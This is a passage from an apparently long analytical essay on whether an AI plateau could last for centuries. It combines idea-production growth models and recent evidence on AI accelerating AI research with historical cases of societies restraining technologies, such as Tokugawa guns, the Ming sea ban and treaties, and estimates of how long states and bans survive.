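where g is the starting growth rate and A starts at 1. When β is less than 1, growth accelerates. When β is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady percentage. When β is more than 1, growth still slows down, but less than before. With the whole economy's β of 3, a tenfold gain takes about 5,000 years instead of 33,000. That is a big improvement, but it would not be enough to end a plateau within a few centuries if the threshold were that high.

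Real research also needs computing for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, times research computing raised to the power 0.45. Ten times as much labour with the same computing then makes progress only 3.5 times as fast. Limited computing is therefore a bottleneck, but a modest one over centuries. If algorithms have a β of 1 and start out improving threefold a year, computing stays fixed, and AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, then algorithms would be about 68,000 times as efficient after 300 years, compared with about 330 times if labour had stayed constant. Growth would slow throughout, so there would be no explosion, but the difference could easily decide whether the plateau lasted.

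The best evidence on how much AI already contributes is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at the company, studying internal data and interviewing staff. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year. Different methods give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

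Tadepalli disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing for experiments, which also speeds up progress. Allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This matters for a plateau because, after a slump in investment, a company could keep its AI researchers at little cost but might not be able to keep expanding its computing.

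Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A few months of data can't show whether it will compound for that long, but they make it hard to argue that research effort has already stopped growing.

A laboratory also needs good judgment about which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research problems. A model or a human expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer carried out the work for all participants. Each participant had 40 hours on one H100 chip. The standard was the best human attempt at each problem, from a pool of 24 experts. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same results with 2.3 times less computing (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). If this carried over to a real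 laboratory, it would be like having 2.3 times as much computing for experiments, which in Tadepalli's model would speed up progress by about 45%.

By this measure, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. The tasks also supplied the problem and gave quick feedback, and someone trying to end a technical plateau might have neither advantage. Being able to run short experiments efficiently would be much less useful if the missing idea took ten years to test, or if nobody knew which question to ask.

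Results on less clearly defined work are weaker. Epoch AI tested models on jobs that its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models met about 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested newer models and found that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts. That is a serious weakness if progress needs a new method, but the evidence covers models from a single year, when they were improving quickly.

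Research effort therefore seems unlikely to shrink on a technical plateau that began in December 2026. It would shrink only if people stopped using AI for research or if AI couldn't help with the remaining problems. Even a small contribution from AI would remove the ceiling on technology, as long as somebody kept making chips to run it. Suppose human effort shrinks by 1% a year forever, while AI supplies a constant amount of research equal to 5% of today's human effort. With β at 3, technology would double after about 2,700 years instead of never doubling. If AI supplied 50%, technology would double after about 280 years.

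A steady supply of AI research makes a permanent plateau much less likely, but a plateau could still last several centuries if β is high and AI's contribution is small.

### How long stagnation might last, and what could end it

MacAskill discusses stagnation in a chapter of his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. A Happier World's video summary of the chapter gives what it calls a conservative estimate that each doubling of technology takes four times as much research as the previous one, which corresponds to a β of 2. With constant effort, if the first doubling took ten years, the next four would take 40, 160, 640 and 2,560 years. Societies have so far avoided this slowdown by putting more people into research, but they cannot keep doing so indefinitely, because only a limited share of the population can be researchers and the population itself may stop growing.

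MacAskill compares a future world with fewer people and harder problems to one in which all new technology comes from Switzerland. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, quotes this passage and objects that it overlooks how many people elsewhere could become researchers if they had a Swiss level of education. If such education multiplied research effort by five, with β at 2 and growth starting at 1% a year, the first doubling would take 30 years instead of 150, and three doublings would take 630 years instead of 3,150. Education could postpone stagnation for a long time, although each doubling would still take four times as long as the last.

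Schliesser also doubts that growth models can support forecasts this long, because small errors in a model matter more the further ahead one looks. In the idea equation, for example, with constant effort and growth starting at 1% a year, a tenfold gain takes 900 years if β is 1, about 5,000 if it is 2, and 33,000 if it is 3. Jones warned that his results on shrinking populations were not a forecast, partly because AI might keep ideas coming.

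The past examples in the video are shorter. Progress in the Greek city-states levelled off for a couple of centuries after 300 BC, and science in the Islamic world slowed from the twelfth century onward. Both were regional, like the past collapses that Bostrom discusses, so they are weak precedents for worldwide stagnation. But a single society might end even worldwide stagnation by resuming large-scale research, just as a single state might leave a treaty. If ten large societies each had an independent 0.1% chance of doing so in any year, the average wait would be about a century. If they shared one culture and made the same choices, it would be about a thousand years.

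MacAskill thinks AI could restart growth by doing the research that a smaller population could not. On a technical plateau, AI is assumed not to have reached this point yet. A renewed population boom could also help, as could biotechnology, if people cloned exceptionally able scientists or used genetic engineering to produce more of them. Any of these could bring transformative AI closer, because the new researchers could work on AI too. But MacAskill expects laws and strong social norms to hinder the biological route. He notes that human cloning is already technically within reach and that the world has decided not to pursue it.

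## How long societies have held technologies back

Most laws against cloning people are less than thirty years old, and nobody has had much to gain by breaking them. A ban on transformative AI would have to last far longer, and people would have much more to gain by breaking it. Whether it could last depends on whether competing societies always push one another into adopting powerful technologies. If they do, a cultural plateau can last only until one society defects. If they don't, there should be examples of societies that held such a technology back for a long time.

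### How competition favours powerful technologies

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that competition between societies drives the adoption of powerful technologies over the long run, even if technology has no momentum of its own. Under this theory, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, people in each society can decide what to build and what to forbid, and over a few decades their values may matter more than anything else. But a society that rejects a powerful technology becomes poorer or weaker than neighbours that adopt it, and must then copy them or risk defeat. After long enough, most surviving societies will have adopted the technology, whatever their members would have preferred. Dafoe therefore thinks human choice can explain much of what happens in one place at one time, while competition explains more of what happens worldwide over centuries.

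How long is long enough depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose a country with 1% of world output adopts a technology that everyone else has banned. Its economy catches up with the rest of the world combined after

T = ln R / ln((1 + a)/(1 + b))

years, where R is the size of the rest of the world's economy relative to the country's own (here 99), a is the country's yearly growth rate and b is everyone else's. If the country grows at 2% and the others at 1%, this takes 466 years. At 5% against 2% it takes 159 years, and at 20% against 2% only 28. A ban could thus survive for centuries alongside a defector that gained only slightly faster growth, because the others would feel little pressure to follow. Military advantages can work much faster, since a country doesn't need half the world's output to win a war.

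Bostrom also writes that in the past, when one country adopted policies that ended growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. This pattern might end under what he calls a *singleton*, a world order with only one independent decision-maker at the highest level. A singleton would have no outside competitor to punish it for standing still, and new methods of surveillance might also protect it from revolt. It could therefore keep a ban that none of its parts could have kept alone. No singleton has ever existed, so the closest precedents are large states that for a time had little to fear from foreigners.

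### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japanese smiths began copying Portuguese guns in the 1540s, and by the 1590s about 30% of the country's soldiers carried firearms. Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College, claimed in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun* that Japan then went back to swords for more than two centuries. His account became a favourite example of a society that gave up a military technology.

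Japanese historians reject Perrin's account, as Enomoto explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018). The ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered farmers to hand over their weapons in 1588, but mainly to stop them carrying swords, which marked out the warrior class. Farmers kept guns for hunting and for driving animals off their crops. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while the lord's warriors had 200. In the mountain villages of Shiiba, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745. The number of guns there had risen to 586 by 1836, a time when Perrin describes Japan as almost free of them.

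The Tokugawa government restricted how people made and used guns. From 1607 it controlled where gunsmiths could work and what they could sell. Gunsmiths in the city of Sakai made almost 3,900 guns in 1653 but no more than about 500 a year by 1700, and the design hardly changed. Officials kept registers of village guns, and villagers decided which of their neighbours they could trust with one. Enomoto mentions a man who lost his gun because the village thought him selfish. An ordinance of 1610 made death the penalty for everyone in a village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Lords and protesting farmers also had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other. Farmers brought guns to protests but fired them only as signals.

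So Japan restrained the use and improvement of guns for about two centuries, but did not abandon them. Its conditions were also unusually favourable, since after 1638 it had no serious civil war and no foreign enemy. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *A Giant Step Back* (1979), a review of Perrin's book, doubted that a closed feudal country at peace could show that technology is controllable. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's guns were badly out of date. Several domains bought modern rifles, and within fifteen years they had used them to overthrow the government. This is close to what Dafoe's theory would predict.

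### Ships in Ming China and printing in the Ottoman Empire

In 1371 the first Ming emperor ordered that "not a single plank is allowed out to sea". The ban applied to private voyages. The court sent enormous fleets as far as East Africa between 1405 and 1433, and then stopped. *Isolation, Neglect, and Decay* (2019) describes how the Jiajing emperor closed the entire coast in 1525. Under one Ming order, offenders faced the most severe punishment and their families had to do military service on the frontier.

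Enforcement was much weaker than these penalties suggest. Local officials wanted trade and often allowed fishing, which gave smugglers an excuse to own boats. In the 1520s Japan's silver mines boomed, and since China wanted silver, smuggling became far more profitable. The government responded with a crackdown from 1550 to 1567. Pirate attacks then rose along the whole coast, but the rise was 1.3 times greater in places well suited to making silk, according to *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China* (2014). This suggests many of the pirates were traders whom the ban had put out of business. The court lifted the ban in 1567, after the Jiajing emperor died.

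The Ming ban was formally in force for 196 years, and no foreign power ended it. It failed because the profits from breaking it grew and the government could not make its own officials and subjects obey. A singleton would face the same difficulty, because its officials and subjects would still be tempted to break a ban for profit even if it had no foreign rivals. The Ming ban's failure did not stop the next dynasty, the Qing, from imposing its own ban on private seafaring from 1656 to 1684.

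Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, argues that the surviving sources do not support the traditional story that two Ottoman sultans banned Muslims from printing, in 1485 and 1515, and that the ban held until 1727. She traces the story to early modern Europeans and says Ottoman writers picked it up from them in the nineteenth century and historians in the twentieth. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)* also calls the two bans unfounded.

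The known dates of Ottoman printing fit indifference better than prohibition. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by 1493. In 1588 the sultan gave two Italian merchants permission to import books printed in Arabic, according to Leber (2025) in *Dealing with Printing in Sixteenth-Century Constantinople*. The first Turkish-Muslim press opened in 1727 with a later sultan's support, according to Titleman in *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*. In his decree, that sultan listed as many as ten benefits of printing and predicted that books would become numerous. They did not, and Ayalon writes in *The Arabic Print Revolution* that printing in Turkish and Arabic began in earnest only in the nineteenth century.

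Some restrictions may have been real, as *Early Muslim Printing* maintains that Ottoman Muslims could not print religious texts in Arabic script until after 1800. But it also emphasizes readers' taste in books and lithography, a technique from the 1790s that could reproduce handwriting. If that is right, printing spread partly because a new kind of printing suited Ottoman readers. A society that neglected AI out of distaste might similarly adopt it once someone developed a more appealing form.

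The Ottoman delay in adopting the printing press was the longest of the three, at roughly three centuries, and had the least force behind it. The Ottomans adopted cannon early and used them to take Constantinople in 1453, so they were not hostile to foreign inventions in general. They fought European armies for centuries and would have lost battles without cannon, while the lack of printed books did no such immediate harm. Rivalry seems to have led them to adopt cannon much faster than the press.

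### Modern restraints

Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, divides moratoriums on technology into those that people quickly lifted and those that became indefinite bans. His first example of a quick one is the moratorium on recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments in case they created dangerous microbes, and researchers voluntarily complied. In February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Most of them trusted these precautions, although they had not proved that the experiments were safe. A halt to AI might end just as quickly if experts came to trust comparable precautions.

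Barnett cites nuclear testing as one example of a moratorium that became permanent, but the first moratorium broke down. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and the United States soon followed. In 1963 the three signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China did not join, and continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Nobody has proved that a signatory broke the treaty, but in 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash over the southern ocean that many analysts attribute to a test by Israel, another signatory. The treaty also did little to restrict its signatories, because they could move their tests underground and keep improving their weapons.

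The treaty against biological weapons, which took effect in 1975, banned countries from developing or stockpiling them but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the truth, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. A major power had therefore broken the treaty for most of two decades while outsiders could only suspect it. The treaty survived, partly because the secret weapons never gave the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. If a secret programme had produced transformative AI instead, the period without it would have ended before outsiders found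 out.

Restraint on human reproductive technologies rests mostly on national laws. Many countries banned human cloning soon after the public learned in 1997 of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell and the only success in 277 attempts. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. Many countries also forbid germline editing, which changes genes that a child can pass on. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a six-year-old method that an ordinary biology laboratory could afford. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and no wave of imitators followed. Barnett thinks it is unclear whether such bans will ever end, unless they become infeasible to enforce.

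A rich country can give up a useful technology even when its neighbours keep it. Germany closed its last three nuclear reactors in April 2023, twelve years after a supposedly temporary moratorium, while France kept dozens running. In the United States, building new reactors stayed legal, but Barnett notes that total nuclear capacity has been essentially flat since 1990. Construction did not stop entirely, and two new reactors started up in Georgia in 2023 and 2024.

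| Restraint | Dates | Scope | Enforcement | How it ended | Decisive advantage for users? | Did cheaper methods erode it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns, Japan | 1607 to 1850s | One country | Licences, registers, village checks | Foreign warships, civil war | Yes, against foreign armies | No |
| Private seafaring, Ming China | 1371 to 1567 | One country | Harsh penalties, often ignored | Smuggling, piracy, a new emperor | No, but large profits | No, higher profits did |
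| Muslim printing, Ottoman Empire | About 1493 to 1800s | One community | Disputed, probably weak | Official support, new technique | No | Yes, lithography |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | 1974 to 1975 | Worldwide | Voluntary | Agreed safety rules | No | No |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | 1963 onwards | Most countries | Satellites and other detectors | Still in force | No, underground tests sufficed | No |
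| Biological weapons | 1975 onwards | Nearly all countries | No inspections | Still in force despite Soviet breach | Doubtful | Not yet, but the risk is growing |
| Human cloning | Mostly 1990s onwards | Many countries | National laws | Still in force | No | Not so far |
| Germline editing | Mostly 1990s onwards | Many countries | National laws, professional norms | Still in force despite 2018 breach | No, benefits take a generation | Partly |
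| Nuclear power, Germany | 2011 onwards | One country | National law | Still in force | No | No |
| New reactors, United States | Late 1970s to 2010s | One country | Strict licensing, high costs | Two new reactors | No | No |

### Restraint where the prize is large

Some restraints in the table were worldwide, lasted for centuries or denied their participants a decisive advantage, but none did all three. Japan's restraint on guns comes closest to combining the last two, but it lasted only while Japan had no dangerous enemy. The others mostly concern technologies that a country doesn't need to stay secure. We would expect this pattern if competition ends only the restraints that put their participants at a serious disadvantage.

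Few technologies offer a greater military advantage than nuclear weapons, yet Germany, Japan and dozens of other countries that could probably build them have not. Many of these countries can hold back because an ally with nuclear weapons promises to defend them. This helps explain why the weapons spread slowly, but it is a poor model for a lasting AI plateau, which would end once a single country had transformative AI.

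Cheaper methods ended few of these restraints. In Germany, falling prices probably helped sustain the restraint, because wind and solar power became much cheaper while the country was closing its reactors, which made the loss easier to bear. A restraint may last longer if people have an acceptable substitute. On an AI plateau, the permitted systems could be that substitute for many tasks, though the closer they came to the forbidden ones, the harder it would be to keep the two separate. Unlike nuclear reactors, the forbidden AI systems would probably keep getting cheaper, as gene editing did.

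Other cases suggest that large incentives to pursue a technology do not guarantee that people will pursue it. AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace helped to found, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for people or institutions that could have expected substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three such cases, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of the value at stake.

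The largest case is geoengineering, which would deliberately cool the planet, for example by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Scientists and environmental groups have opposed even the experiments that would have to come first. The second case is challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine faster. AI Impacts estimates that these trials could have been worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion for Covid-19 and saved between 100,000 and a million lives. It values the third case, nuclear power, far lower, at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year in the countries that resisted it.

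If these figures are even roughly right, people have passed up gains about a thousand times as large as those from nuclear power. That is good evidence against the idea that someone will always pursue a technology if the gains are large enough. But most of the benefit of a cooler planet would go to other countries, and an early vaccine saves the lives of many people outside the company that tested it. Whoever took the risk would also take most of the blame if something went wrong. With transformative AI, a country could hope to keep much of the wealth and all of the military power for itself, so rivalry would push much harder against restraint. The project also uses a broad standard that includes cases in which people merely showed hesitation or caution (Korzekwa 2023, *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*).

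### How far the record can be trusted

A restraint that fails tends to leave more evidence than one that succeeds. Ming officials wrote a great deal about smugglers and pirates, but a technology nobody developed leaves few documents and no ruins. Suppose societies try a hundred restraints and twenty fail. If historians know about all twenty failures but only ten of the eighty successes, two-thirds of the known cases will be failures, even though only one-fifth of all restraints failed. Restraints may therefore succeed more often than they appear to.

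Famous stories can also bias the record the other way, by making restraint look longer or stricter than it was. Perrin's account of Japan appealed to people who hoped to get rid of nuclear weapons, and the supposed Ottoman ban appealed to Europeans who wanted to explain why another empire had fallen behind. These are two of the best-known examples of a society holding back a technology for centuries, and both turned out to be much weaker when historians checked the sources.

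The modern cases are better documented but too recent to be good evidence about what can last for centuries. The treaty against atmospheric nuclear tests has lasted 63 years. A treaty with a constant 1.1% chance of collapsing each year would have an even chance of lasting that long, but only about a 4% chance of lasting 300 years. So the treaty's survival so far is compatible with both a very durable ban and one that will probably fail within a century or so.

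Almost all of these restraints also existed in a world of competing states, so we can use them to study how rivalry affects a ban, but not what would happen without rivals. Japan and Ming China are the closest cases to a singleton. Japan's controls mostly held until outsiders arrived, while China's broke down from within.

### Bans that must outlive their states

Even a ban that no rival undermines needs somebody to enforce it, and states do not last very long. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) describes a study of the lifetimes of 324 premodern states by Marten Scheffer, Timothy Kohler and colleagues. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers apply to patients, to compare the number of states that ended at each age with the number that had lasted until then. If age made no difference, a state that reached its two-hundredth year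 would be as likely to end that year as a state in its twentieth.

The team found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then stayed roughly level. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports a similar result for a second collection, of 291 societies, and puts the average lifetime of a state at about 200 years. Some states lasted much longer because the risk stopped rising, but Washington State University reports an upper limit of around 300 years for Chinese states and dynasties over the past two millennia.

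These lifetimes depend partly on what counts as the end of a state. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, describes compiling the data with a colleague from earlier lists, an encyclopedia of empires and other histories. They used the dates that experts commonly accept, and recorded a range where experts disagreed. A state could count as ended if its society collapsed, but also if one ruling family replaced another or a republic became an empire. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that an empire's risk of ending did not depend on its age. The larger MOROS sample is more convincing, but modern states may behave differently from ancient ones.

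Whether a ban on AI lasts depends mainly on what each new government does. Suppose ten powerful states must all uphold the ban, and each state's regime has a constant 1-in-200 chance of ending in any year. Over 300 years, about fifteen regimes would end. The chance that all ten original regimes survived would be about one in three million, so a ban that depended on their survival would almost certainly fail. The table gives the chance that the ban survives if each new regime independently decides whether to keep it.

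| Chance that a new regime keeps the ban | Ban lasts 300 years | Ban lasts 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06% | practically none |
| 90% | 22% | practically none |
| 99% | 86% | 22% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 86% |

New regimes often keep old restraints. The Tokugawa continued Hideyoshi's controls on weapons, and Russia took over the Soviet Union's treaty obligations in 1991, including those on nuclear tests and biological weapons. So a 90% or higher chance that a new regime would keep a ban on AI seems possible, at least while it gives up little by doing so. But a regime might drop the ban if it came to power by promising to break with the past, or if it needed AI to survive a civil war.

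In the data on states, the risk of ending rises and then levels off, with no sign of a later fall, so regimes would keep changing for as long as a ban lasted. The ban could be permanent only if each new regime were more likely than the last to keep it, and the chance of one refusing fell quickly towards zero. Laws alone seem unlikely to achieve this, but religions and customs sometimes outlast many states. Jews, for example, have avoided pork for well over two thousand years, under dozens of governments and often with no state of their own. They could do so partly because nobody gained power over them by eating it. AI Impacts lists dietary restrictions among the cases it has not yet investigated.
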